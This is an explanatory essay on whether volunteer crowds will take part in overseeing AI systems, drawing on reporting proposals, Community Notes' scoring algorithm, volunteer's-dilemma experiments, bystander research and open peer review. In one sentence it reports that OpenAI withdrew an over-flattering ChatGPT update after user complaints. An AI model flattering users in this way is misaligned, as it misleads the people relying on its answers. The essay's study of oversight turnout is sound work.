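# Will volunteer crowds show up to oversee AI systems?

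## What is crowd oversight of AI, and who proposes it?

In crowd oversight, many people outside the organisation that built an AI system check its outputs. They may be customers, patients, professionals who use the system at work, or interested strangers. Developers test their systems before release but cannot foresee everything people will do with them, so researchers and policy advisers have proposed several ways for the public to catch problems that the tests miss. Most of these proposals depend at least partly on people who have no duty to take part.

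Suppose a doctor uses an AI medical scribe, software that drafts the clinical note from what the doctor and patient say. The draft says the patient takes a medicine every day, when the doctor said every other day. The doctor corrects the error, so this patient is safe, but the scribe may well make the same mistake with another patient. For a report to help prevent that, the busy doctor has to know that a reporting channel exists and think it's worth a minute to use. Somebody then has to compare the report with others and notice that the scribe makes mistakes with medication schedules. That person must also be able to get the vendor to fix the problem, or at least to warn other clinicians. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses scheduling errors like this one to illustrate its proposal, which draws in part on clinicians' feedback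 about a real scribe product.

### Four jobs for a crowd

The doctor could report the bad experience, which is probably the easiest job an organiser can give a crowd. The reporter has already run into the problem, so reporting it takes only another minute or two of typing, or less with a button next to the answer. Recognising the problem can be the hard part. A doctor can spot a wrong schedule immediately, but a loan applicant refused by a bank's algorithm cannot tell from that one refusal whether the algorithm treats a whole group unfairly.

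Rating means judging outputs that someone else has selected, for instance by marking an answer as helpful or unhelpful. There are always more outputs to rate. A rating can take seconds, but a careful one may take several minutes, because someone rating a factual claim should open the source and read it.

Investigating a system means setting out to find its faults. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people do this with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written prompts. The researchers recruited them through Craigslist and Nextdoor, and ten of the 11 had never used such a program. Each looked for harmful biases for 20 to 30 minutes, then for another 20 with on-screen aids. One participant typed "An African man and his car", suspected from the results that the program associated certain objects with certain people, and then prompted it to place the same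 man and car in the U.S. and in Africa. This required no technical training, but it did require testing a hypothesis, and the session took most of an hour.

Ruling means settling disputed cases, such as whether a reported answer was harmful or whether a correction should stand. Someone who rules has to hear both sides and be available when the case comes up. The work takes ordinary judgement, but the losing side has to live with the result, so it matters a good deal who decides. Deliberative forums on AI are similar, in that members of the public discuss a question at length before giving a view. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes two such forums, which over two years brought together 1,500 people from six countries to deliberate about chatbots and agents. These forums mostly consider general principles, though, and settling a steady stream of disputed answers would require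 people to serve repeatedly.

An organiser can fill any of these jobs by open call or by assignment. An open call invites anyone eligible to act, without asking anyone in particular. An assignment gives a specific person a specific item to review, whether or not that person may refuse. For example, a report button in the scribe is an open call, while a hospital asking a particular doctor to check Tuesday's notes is making an assignment.

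The participation rate can mean the share of potential reviewers who take part or the share of items that get any review. If ten clinicians out of a thousand check every note that the scribe drafts, participation is 1% of people and 100% of items. An open call also brings self-selection. Reviewers choose whether to take part and what to review, so they differ from the wider population. Suppose the scribe makes 100 errors on each of two wards, and staff report 20 of them on the first ward and 5 on the second. The hospital could easily conclude that the scribe makes four times as many errors on the first ward.

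### The case for asking the public

Supporters of crowd oversight base their case on what users know. Dai and colleagues argue that individual reports reveal "unknown unknowns", faults that nobody had thought to test for, because users bring a cultural background and a working context that a central evaluation team lacks. Deng and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and found a recurring stereotype of disabled people as wheelchair users who are sad, lonely and inactive. By this argument, oversight doesn't need many volunteers, but they must have relevant knowledge and use it. Most of the 11 participants in Deng and colleagues' own study did not draw on personal experience unprompted.

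A separate argument is that reports of real failures would let regulators assess AI risks themselves, without relying wholly on industry for information. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, observe that regulators know far less about these risks than developers do, and that developers have reasons to keep quiet, including legal liability and damage to their reputation. Regulators also have little money to close this gap. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024, while Anthropic, a single developer, had secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon.

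Dai and colleagues ground legitimacy in the consent of the governed, which they describe as a continuing process in which citizens can vote in an election and also object to what the government does afterward. They argue that most work on "democratic" AI gives the public a say in how developers build a system but no chance to object once it is in use. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, make a similar complaint about an earlier stage, when a small number of people choose the training data, the objectives and whether to build a system at all.

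Poor turnout weakens the legitimacy argument most. Three alert doctors who volunteer can expose a fault in a scribe, but they can hardly give or withhold consent on behalf of everyone it affects. Bachmann and colleagues offer a partial solution by accepting that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators may stand in for the wider public where a decision needs technical expertise. Fewer people then need to turn up, but this raises the question of whom the intermediaries speak for.

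Supporters have not settled who the public is, either. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a two-day workshop at UC Berkeley, considers three groups. The first is users, whose chat logs show how they behave in real life but rarely why. The second is study participants. Researchers can ask them detailed questions but typically pay them up to $10 an hour, and the workshop could not say how that rate affects who takes part. The third is anyone who wants to report, and this is the only option that depends entirely on an open call.

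### The proposals and the turnout they assume

Aggregated individual reporting means collecting reports of bad experiences with one AI system and acting on the patterns among them. Dai and colleagues define it by three entities. The evaluated system is what the reports are about, such as the scribe. The affected population is everyone who may report, which could include patients as well as the clinicians who use the tool. The mechanism administrator collects the reports and decides what to do about them. The administrator can be the system's developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency or a nonprofit. A developer can repair the system directly but can also ignore the findings, while an outsider has to push for changes through the press or the courts.

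These entities interact through three components: individual reports, aggregation of the reports over time into an evaluation of the system, and action when the evaluation reaches some condition. Dai and colleagues explain why aggregation matters by comparing two American reporting channels. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Complainants get replies, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from the complaints taken together. Administrators of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, by contrast, look across reports for side effects that appear more often than the background rate. Later analysis of these reports helped show that the risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

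A scheme that looks for patterns needs enough reports for a pattern to show, and some idea of who sends them. Dai and colleagues describe a version for loan decisions in which the administrator runs a sequential hypothesis test, which analyzes reports as they arrive and stops when the evidence against fair treatment is strong enough. The test depends on an assumption about how much reporting rates can differ between groups, the same problem as with the two hospital wards.

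Dai and colleagues acknowledge that "users may not submit reports even if the mechanism technically exists", because reporting may be too much trouble or people may never hear of it. They list possible remedies, including a report option inside the product, advertisements, payment for reports that prove correct, and public summaries of what others have found, but leave open which would work. They also know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for an AI system. In the best-known case of users forcing a change, complaints on social media led OpenAI to withdraw an over-flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025.

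Flaw disclosure needs fewer people. According to Dai and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues (2025) set out the legal and policy background, a taxonomy of existing disclosure methods, and a sample reporting workflow with a worksheet for the person who reports. The approach comes from computer security, where an outsider who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, sometimes in return for a payment called a bounty. Such programmes usually deal with flaws one report at a time, so a single competent report may be enough, even if most users never report anything. But somebody has to look for the flaw and describe it well enough for the developer to act on it.

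Gailmard and colleagues' proposal, adverse-event reporting, depends least on volunteers. A government body would collect structured reports of harmful events, as regulators already do for drugs, medical devices and aviation. After reviewing 11 existing reporting systems, they propose a hybrid in which developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and businesses further down the supply chain could report voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise says that any such system has to specify who must report and who may.

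The duty on developers is a response to under-reporting, which Gailmard and colleagues note is a problem in voluntary systems even when they shield reporters from liability. Some events may still go unreported under a duty, because a developer may never learn what went wrong in a private conversation, and a user can report an event only after recognising it as one. Report counts also mislead without a base rate. If one chatbot has fifty reports and another has five, the regulator learns little about which is safer until it knows how many people use each, and developers hold that information.

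User-led auditing asks more of each person than any of these. Deng and colleagues built a platform, also named WeAudit, on which users compare the outputs of two prompts side by side, see what others have found, write a structured report, and then discuss and verify one another's reports. In a three-week study, 45 users audited Stable Diffusion with it. The researchers then showed the results to 10 people who build generative AI products. They found the results useful and could imagine fitting the method into their own work. This is decent evidence that ordinary users can investigate an AI system if given the tools, but the researchers recruited these users, so the study doesn't show whether people would volunteer unasked. All seven industry practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed at the start of the project were also recruiting outside testers, through crowdsourcing platforms.

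### How Community Notes works

None of these proposals has yet produced a long public record of who turns up, but Community Notes has. On X, formerly Twitter, Community Notes lets users write notes on posts, and other users' ratings decide which notes appear. Twitter launched it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and the company publishes the code and data. People write most of the posts it checks, so it is mainly a comparison for crowd oversight of AI and only occasionally an example of it. Community Notes has one advantage, which is that any contributor may come across a misleading public post, whereas usually only one person sees a bad chatbot answer.

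To apply to join Community Notes, a user needs at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, X told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it admitted people every week through a randomised process and had 800,000 contributors.

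Newcomers may rate notes but not write them. Each starts with a Rating Impact score of zero, which rises when the newcomer's rating of a note matches the note's final status and falls when it does not. At a score of five, the newcomer may start writing. Newcomers must therefore do unpaid rating first, and they advance by agreeing with the final verdicts or at least predicting them. Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* adds that writers whose notes repeatedly end up as Not Helpful lose points and may temporarily lose the right to write.

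A writer can attach a note to any post, saying whether the post is misleading and why. Other users can request a note, and if enough of them request one for the same post, X alerts writers with a strong record. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that, since July 2025, outsiders have also been able to run AI programs that write notes, though human raters still judge the results. Users can do three of the four jobs, since requesting a note is a kind of reporting, writing one takes some investigation, and users also rate the notes. An algorithm does the fourth job, ruling, based on those ratings.

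Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records these as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the pilot the note with the most helpful ratings won. That gave an advantage to whichever political side had more raters on hand, because contributors tended to favour notes by their own side. Twitter replaced the count with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours items approved by raters who usually disagree with one another. For each rater $u$ and note $n$ the algorithm predicts a rating:

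$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient this rater is compared with others. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings without data on anyone's politics. If both numbers have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The last term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for leniency and viewpoint.

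The software chooses all these values together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03), so the software explains as much as it can by viewpoint before raising $i_n$. If raters on one side love a note and raters on the other side reject it, the product $f_u f_n$ fits that pattern well, and $i_n$ stays low. If both sides like the note, the product cannot fit the ratings, because it cannot be positive for raters at opposite ends of the scale, so the software has to raise $i_n$. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) summarizes the result as a requirement that a note have sufficiently high predicted ratings from both camps.

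A note becomes Currently Rated Helpful, and visible to everyone, when $i_n$ reaches 0.40 and the note passes further checks, including that $f_n$ is not too far to either side. It becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful when $i_n$ is −0.08 or below, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Every note starts at Needs More Ratings, and notes between the two thresholds stay there. A note that qualifies as helpful waits briefly in a preview state before the public sees it. A note's status can change until it locks two weeks after the note is created. X states that its own teams cannot edit notes, and a post's author can ask for additional review of a note on the post.

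Mohammadi and colleagues found that, over the first four years of Community Notes on X, 8.3% of all notes reached Helpful status, which makes them visible on posts, after an average delay of 26 hours, and 87.7% remained at Needs More Ratings. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that had appeared on posts between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status and disappeared.

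Some of those notes divide the two camps or are simply poor. Others lack raters, because the penalty on $i_n$ makes the threshold partly a test of turnout. Laprevotte shows that a note with $k$ ratings passes only if

$$\bar{r} \geq 0.40\left(1 + \frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average amount by which its ratings beat what the model expects from those raters' leniency and viewpoint. With 10 ratings the note needs an average of about 0.76. With 100 ratings, 0.44 is enough. In effect every note begins life with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, and real people have to outweigh them. The rule has a sound purpose, since it stops a handful of friends from publishing a note in its first minutes.

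It also leaves good notes waiting for raters who may not come. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes with the status Needs More Ratings that had failed only on the 0.40 threshold, and calculated that 178,783 of them, about a third, would pass if they kept receiving ratings as good as those they already had. Among those old enough to have a full history, 44.3% got no more ratings from raters who had earned full status after the note's first day, and 68.8% got none after the third.

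## Why might nobody check when everybody could?

Community Notes has hundreds of thousands of contributors, yet many notes stop attracting ratings within a day or two, perhaps because each contributor is tempted to leave the rating to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this temptation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

In the game, $N$ people would each gain $b$ if at least one of them checked a particular answer from an AI system. Checking lowers the checker's payoff by $c$, which is less than $b$, so anyone who checks ends up with $b - c$. Anyone who abstains gets the full $b$ if somebody else checks and nothing if nobody does. Everyone decides at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

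A selfish person does best here by checking if they expect nobody else to, because $b - c$ is positive, and by saving the effort if they expect someone else to check. In most free-rider problems, a selfish person does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

### How a bigger crowd can check less

The game has $N$ equilibria in which one person checks and all the others rely on that person. These are the best outcomes for the group, but strangers who cannot talk have no way to settle who the one person is. (An organiser could settle it by naming a reviewer, an approach that other experiments test directly.) If nothing distinguishes the players, the natural prediction is that each of them abstains with the same probability $q$. For people to leave the choice to chance like this, checking and abstaining must be equally attractive:

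$$b - c = b\left(1 - q^{N-1}\right)$$

The left side is the payoff from checking. The right side is the payoff from abstaining, which is $b$ times the chance that at least one of the other $N-1$ people checks. Solving for $q$, and then raising it to the power $N$ to get the chance that everyone abstains, gives

$$q = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(N-1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{nobody checks}) = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

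Suppose a check takes one minute and catching the error would save each person five, so that $c/b = 0.2$.

| People who could check | Chance that a given person checks | Expected number of checkers | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 1.64 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.61 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.61 | just under 20% |

Going from two people to a thousand brings no more checkers and makes it about five times as likely that nobody checks. By the first equation, each person must face a chance of $c/b$, or 20%, that all the others abstain, whether there is one other person or 999. If the crowd grew and everyone kept checking at the old rate, someone else would almost certainly check the answer, so each person would do better by stopping. People therefore check less often until that chance is back to 20%. The risk that nobody checks also depends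 on whether the remaining person abstains. In a pair, that person has an 80% chance of checking, which lowers the risk to 4%, but in a crowd of a thousand, each person checks so rarely that the risk stays at about 20%.

*Let George Do It* quotes the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups are less likely to get even a minimal amount of a collective good. Diekmann's game makes that claim precise and suggests a remedy. In a large crowd, the chance that nobody acts is close to $c/b$, so if a report button cut the effort of checking and reporting ($c$) to a tenth, that chance would fall from about 20% to about 2%.

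### Why rare errors discourage checking

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that a check is worth something. But most answers from a good AI system are right, so a checker's effort usually turns up no errors. Researchers found a version of this problem in blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly without a central authority.

On a blockchain such as Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions and collects newly issued coins. The other miners are supposed to verify the block, but nobody pays them for it, and a miner who stops to verify falls behind in the next race. Skipping the check is also risky, because a miner who builds on an invalid block may waste the work. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks they haven't checked. In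 July 2015, invalid versions of the Bitcoin ledger persisted because a large portion of miners had been skipping verification, as Wilcox (2015) noted in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*.

It is hard to pay checkers in a way that makes them check. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) presents Truebit, a market in which one party performs a computation for a fee and others check the result. If Truebit paid for every check, a checker could collect the money without looking. If it paid only for errors found, checkers would have to look properly, but they would bother only if they expected to find some, so their reason to check would disappear as errors became rare. This second problem is the form of the verifier's dilemma that matters most for crowd oversight.

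Suppose a careful check costs $2 of somebody's time, catches any error, and earns $100 if there is one. Checking pays only if more than 2% of answers are wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected reward is 10 cents, so a checker who cares about money stops checking. People therefore check the system less as it improves, and if it later gets worse, the new errors could go unnoticed.

Truebit addresses this by planting errors and rewarding people for finding those too. In the example, checking breaks even when 2% of answers contain errors, so the organiser needs to plant errors in at least 1.9% of answers to reach that total. If checkers caught only half of all errors, the total would have to be 4%.

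In Truebit, the party doing the computation prepares a correct and an incorrect solution and commits to both before random numbers determine which one it submits. About one task in a thousand gets a forced error, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell which tasks have forced errors, so they have to check them all. Because the jackpot is rare, it has to pay for about a thousand checks, or $2,000 if each costs $2.

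Planting errors does not make checking cheaper. If 10,000 answers include 10 accidental errors and 190 planted ones, someone who checks them all finds 200 errors and earns $20,000, which just covers 10,000 checks at $2 each. The organiser has paid $2,000 for each real error, and $19,000 of the total went on errors it had planted itself. In return, it gets some assurance that people really looked. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that Truebit's customers would have to pay a verification tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, partly because people may want extra pay for work with such irregular rewards.

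Planting errors has drawbacks besides the expense. A false medication schedule planted in a live clinical note could hurt a patient, so somebody would have to keep the correct version and restore it before anyone relied on the note. Truebit can do this because the correct solution already exists. Planted errors also have to look like real ones, or checkers will learn to find only the plants. And large prizes attract people who want to win them without doing the work, which is why Teutsch and Reitwießner call the forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel". They describe an attacker who reports one forced error a hundred times under different names. Truebit shrinks the payout as reports multiply, so honest checkers who found the same error get almost nothing. Some leave, and the attacker then submits a false result that nobody is left to challenge.

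*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops the planted errors. Several chosen parties perform the same computation, and if they disagree, a dispute starts. Each has to submit something, so nobody can collect a fee by staying silent. This is closer to assigning people to check than to inviting anyone who wants to.

Truebit's designers thought it unrealistic to rely on even one honest person to check without being rewarded. That assumption may be prudent for anonymous computers handling money, but laboratory experiments suggest that it is too pessimistic about people.

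### What people do when they play the game

The equilibrium predicts that in a larger group, each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to have no volunteer at all. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of 2 to 12 people. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but larger groups were more likely to get at least one volunteer. A model that adds some randomness to people's choices can explain this. If each person has even a small chance of volunteering when in equilibrium they would not, a large group will probably contain someone who does. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reaches a similar result by assuming that people dislike unknown odds. In that model,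 large groups always get a volunteer because some members always volunteer and others never do.

In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of up to about 100 people, with each of the 648 participants making a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly the equilibrium prediction. In a group of 103 the equilibrium rate is below 1%, but 21% volunteered, so about 22 people paid when one would have been enough. All 12 groups of 15 had a volunteer, although the equilibrium gives such groups a 48% chance of having none at the lower cost and 79% at the higher. The failures were in small groups, with only 67% of groups of three having a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Kopányi-Peuker ran just four groups larger than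 15, so the finding for very large groups rests mostly on individual choices.

The experiment closest to crowd oversight used real work. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) paid more than 2,000 people on a German online labour market €0.90 each to rate 30 user comments for sentiment and hate speech. They then told the workers that each team needed one volunteer to rate another 30, which took most people 8 to 17 minutes. If anyone on the team agreed, every member would get another €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300.

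These workers did respond to incentives. Among people whose bonus depended only on their own choice, 68% took on the second round, compared with 27% of those offered no bonus. Being able to rely on teammates therefore reduced volunteering, but having 299 teammates reduced it no more than having two. A repeat of the experiment with 2,733 people gave almost the same rates.

Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that the purpose of the work mattered, since researchers were going to use the ratings. In a follow-up with 338 people, they told some workers that nobody would use the second batch. Among those workers, 72% volunteered in teams of three, compared with 55% in teams of 30. Among workers who knew the ratings would be useful, the share fell from 73% to 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With roughly 85 people in each condition, this is only suggestive evidence that purpose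 removes the effect of team size.

A more basic reason not to expect 50% turnout from the public is that an open call doesn't involve a personal request. An employer asked each of these workers directly, minutes after they had done the same task for pay.

### Bystanders

Psychologists have studied a similar problem, the bystander effect, since the 1960s. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The overall difference was about a third of a standard deviation ($g = -0.35$). It was smaller when the situation looked dangerous, which the researchers attribute to people recognising such emergencies faster and more clearly.

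An earlier experiment by Fischer's team shows how large that difference can be. As the British Psychological Society describes it, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Errors in AI output will often resemble the milder case. Even a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong medication schedule, doesn't look like an emergency in a fluent clinical note.

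Footage from street cameras is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and the odds of this rose by a factor of about 1.1 with each additional bystander. The researchers accounted for how long each conflict lasted, but the recordings cannot show that extra bystanders caused the extra help.

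These results are compatible with the bystander effect, because the camera study measured whether anyone helped the victim, while most experiments measured whether one particular person helped. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, but the victim usually got help. Many of the classic experiments could not have found this, since the other "bystanders" were often actors whom the researchers had told not to help.

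A larger crowd can therefore be more likely to produce a helper even if each member is less likely to help. If one person alone would help half the time, and each of 50 people would help 5% of the time, the crowd of 50 would still produce at least one helper in 92% of cases, provided they decide independently. In Diekmann's equilibrium, individual willingness falls fast enough to cancel out the extra numbers, but in these studies it fell more slowly or not at all.

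### Where real volunteers depart from the model

One explanation is that people differ in their willingness to help. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) had 80 participants play a game in which a "victim" lost one of 20 points every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Of the lone bystanders, 61% chose to help immediately, compared with 18% in pairs and 11% in groups of four. Most of the others chose to wait to see if someone else would help. Still, victims eventually got help in 75% of cases with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four. About 30% of participants never helped in any round. There is a 30% chance that a lone bystander is one of these people, but less than a 1% chance that all four members of a group are.

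Checking also takes some people more effort than others. A pharmacist may see at a glance that a dose is wrong, while a patient would have to look it up. Hillenbrand and colleagues use a version of the game in which each person knows only how much effort checking would take them. In equilibrium, people check if the ratio of their effort to the benefit is below some cut-off. A person exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between checking and not checking, so the cut-off must equal the chance that nobody else checks. If the crowd includes people who can check with almost no effort, the cut-off falls towards zero as the crowd grows, and so does the chance that nobody checks. This reverses Diekmann's result for large crowds, but it requires the answer to reach someone like the pharmacist, not just a thousand people who would all have to look it up.

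Some people face no dilemma because they enjoy the task or want to be the one who helps. Campos-Mercade cites an experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues (2019) in which 15% to 36% of participants helped for that reason. The 27% of online workers who rated another 30 comments for no bonus may have had similar motives. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' main experiment, how tiring, dull or upsetting people found the work predicted whether they volunteered, but how long it had taken them did not. Volunteers should therefore be easier to find for interesting errors than for tedious ones.

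Diekmann's players also don't know what the others have done, whereas people watching a street fight can see whether anyone has stepped in. Being able to see this prevents duplicated effort, but it also encourages people to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups did so, and in roughly two-thirds of those the investment came at the very last moment. A false post can do most of its damage while potential fact-checkers wait for one another.

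Expecting others to act does not always make people hold back. The online workers who were most confident that a teammate would volunteer were also the most likely to volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that they didn't want to seem selfish, to themselves or to the employer. This is only a correlation, and people who are willing to help may assume that others are too. But if it reflects a social norm, an organiser might recruit more checkers by showing that many people already take part.

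When AI output is private, people usually can't see whether others are checking it. A doctor reading an AI scribe's note cannot tell whether colleagues have found and reported similar mistakes or have never checked. People may then take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The lab games avoid this problem because experimenters tell every player exactly what is at stake.

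The games also involve a single task that needs only one volunteer. On Community Notes, the one or two volunteers that Diekmann's equilibrium predicts would be too few to get a note published. A crowd overseeing an AI system also has to cover thousands of answers at once. In the online teams of 300, more than 150 people offered to do a job that needed one. The same people could have checked 150 different answers, but they had no way of knowing that they were duplicating one another's work.

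## How many people take part when anyone may review?

Scientific publishing has a long record of open calls for reviewers. A journal normally picks a few experts to referee a paper before publication, but several journals and websites have also invited anyone qualified, or anyone at all, to comment.

### Signed comments on journal papers

In a trial from June to September 2006, the journal *Nature* let authors whose papers had passed the editors' first screening post them online for public comment while the usual referees read them. ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes open peer review, reproduces the journal's own account of the results. *Nature* sent out 1,369 papers for review during the trial, and authors agreed to post 71 of them (5%). Of those, 33 got no comments. The other 38 got 92 comments in total, more than half of them on just eight papers.

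The site averaged 5,600 page views a week and drew roughly one comment for every thousand views. But commenters had to give their names, and according to Science News' *Peer Review under the Microscope*, only scientists associated with a research facility could post.

The editors thought that only four comments raised major points in line with those of the referees, and that none influenced a decision beyond what the referees had said, according to Research Information's *Scientists are reluctant to join in with open peer review*. Many comments were simply compliments. Some authors had stayed out because they feared that rivals would scoop them, especially in very competitive fields, so the trial may have lacked the papers that readers most wanted to discuss. *Nature* could manage with the low turnout because referees were reading every paper anyway. The journals of the European Geosciences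 Union also combine invited referees with open comments.

In 2013, the US National Institutes of Health added PubMed Commons to PubMed, the largest index of biomedical research. Anyone with a paper in the index could post a signed comment on any other, without its authors' consent. NCBI's *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018) announced that the service would close after more than four years because people had commented on only 6,000 of the 28 million indexed articles.

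That is 0.02% of items, a rate that is low partly because the total includes decades of papers that hardly anyone still reads. But PubMed grows by more than a million articles a year, so even if every comment had gone to an article published while the service was running, the rate would have been only about 0.1%.

Participation looks better as a share of people. *PubMed Commons* (Farabough, 2021) cites the service's own figures from March 2017, when 1,637 of its 10,962 members (15%) had commented at least once. But these members had chosen to join, and many more people were eligible. One reader wrote under the closure notice that they had only just learned the service existed. Discussion was also rare, with only one comment on 5,210 of the 6,013 articles Farabough counted.

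### Comments on preprints

Preprints seem a better place to look for volunteers, because authors post these papers online before peer review, often hoping for advice while they can still make changes. Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, studied two large servers for biology and medicine. Of the 52,736 preprints posted there in 2020, 3,850 (7.3%) had at least one comment by late March 2021, after an average of seven and a half months online.

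The researchers classified 1,921 comments from a random sample of these preprints, leaving out the few preprints with more than 20 comments. The median comment was 43 words long. They set aside replies, comments by the preprint's own authors and remarks on other subjects, which left 1,125 comments by outsiders about the preprints' content. Of these, 61.7% contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, most often about the interpretation of the results or the design of the study. Only 8.7% openly questioned a conclusion, and 21 comments (2%) included new data or a new analysis.

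About 78% of the sampled preprints had an outside comment on their content, and the mix of comments was much the same when the researchers counted by preprint. Together with the earlier figures, this suggests that perhaps 3% or 4% of all the 2020 preprints received at least one outside criticism, correction or suggestion on the server.

Organised groups wrote only 75 comments, but these were much fuller. The Sinai Immunology Review Project wrote 54 of them, and the rest came from sources such as journal clubs and graduate classes. Their median length was 426 words, about ten times the overall median, and 74 of the 75 (99%) contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. The study cannot separate the effect of being organised from the kind of person who joins such a group, but the difference is very large. *Recommendations for accelerating open preprint peer review* reports that services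 set up for organised reviewing have since been posting reviews at an increasing rate.

Some preprints count as having comments even though no outsider has reviewed them. Malički, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, found comments on 6% of 56,427 preprints. On 31% of the 1,983 preprints with just one comment, an author of the preprint had written it, usually to announce that a journal had published the paper. If those preprints are not counted as having comments, the rate falls to about 5%. In 65 cases, the only comment was an author's request for feedback, and nobody had replied on the site.

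### What attention and urgency do to turnout

The share of preprints with comments roughly doubled when the subject was COVID-19, but more than four in five still had no public comment. Carneiro and colleagues cite an earlier study that found comments on 16% of a sample of COVID-19 preprints from 2020. *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* (Rzayeva, Henriques and colleagues, 2023) cites another that found comments on 18% of COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and 12% of those on medRxiv.

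The pandemic also changed what people wrote. On COVID-19 preprints, 17.4% of outside comments were not about the preprint's content, compared with 7.9% on other preprints. The COVID-19 comments that did address content were more likely to question the conclusions (10.8% against 4.3%) but less likely to cite references (21% against 35%). Carneiro and colleagues suspected that some commenters came from outside academia and were continuing arguments from social media.

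A single paper can also draw reviewers if it gets enough attention. In January 2014, researchers announced STAP, a surprisingly simple way to make stem cells. Commenters on blogs and on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, played an important part in debunking it quickly, according to *Emerging trends in peer review*. The PubPeer comments alone attracted more than 25,000 views. But few papers make such extraordinary claims, and an ordinary paper with a mistake is unlikely to get this much scrutiny.

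Public counts miss some reviewing. Rzayeva and colleagues surveyed researchers who had written COVID-19 preprints, and 53% of the 673 who completed the survey had received feedback. More than half of that feedback was private, mostly by email. The true rate may be lower, since only about 6% of those invited completed the survey, and people who had received feedback may have been more likely to respond. Still, some readers will evidently tell an author about a problem privately but not publicly. An email can improve the paper, but other readers don't learn about the problem, and nobody can compare it with similar reports.

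### Why PubPeer attracted more comments

PubPeer, launched in 2012, lets people comment on any published paper, anonymously or by name. When PubMed Commons closed, Jefferson and Doshi, in *RIP PubMed commons*, contrasted its 6,000 articles with the about 54,000 comments on PubPeer. That comparison needs some care because PubPeer had copied the comments from PubMed Commons, and in 2016 software had posted comments on PubPeer en masse.

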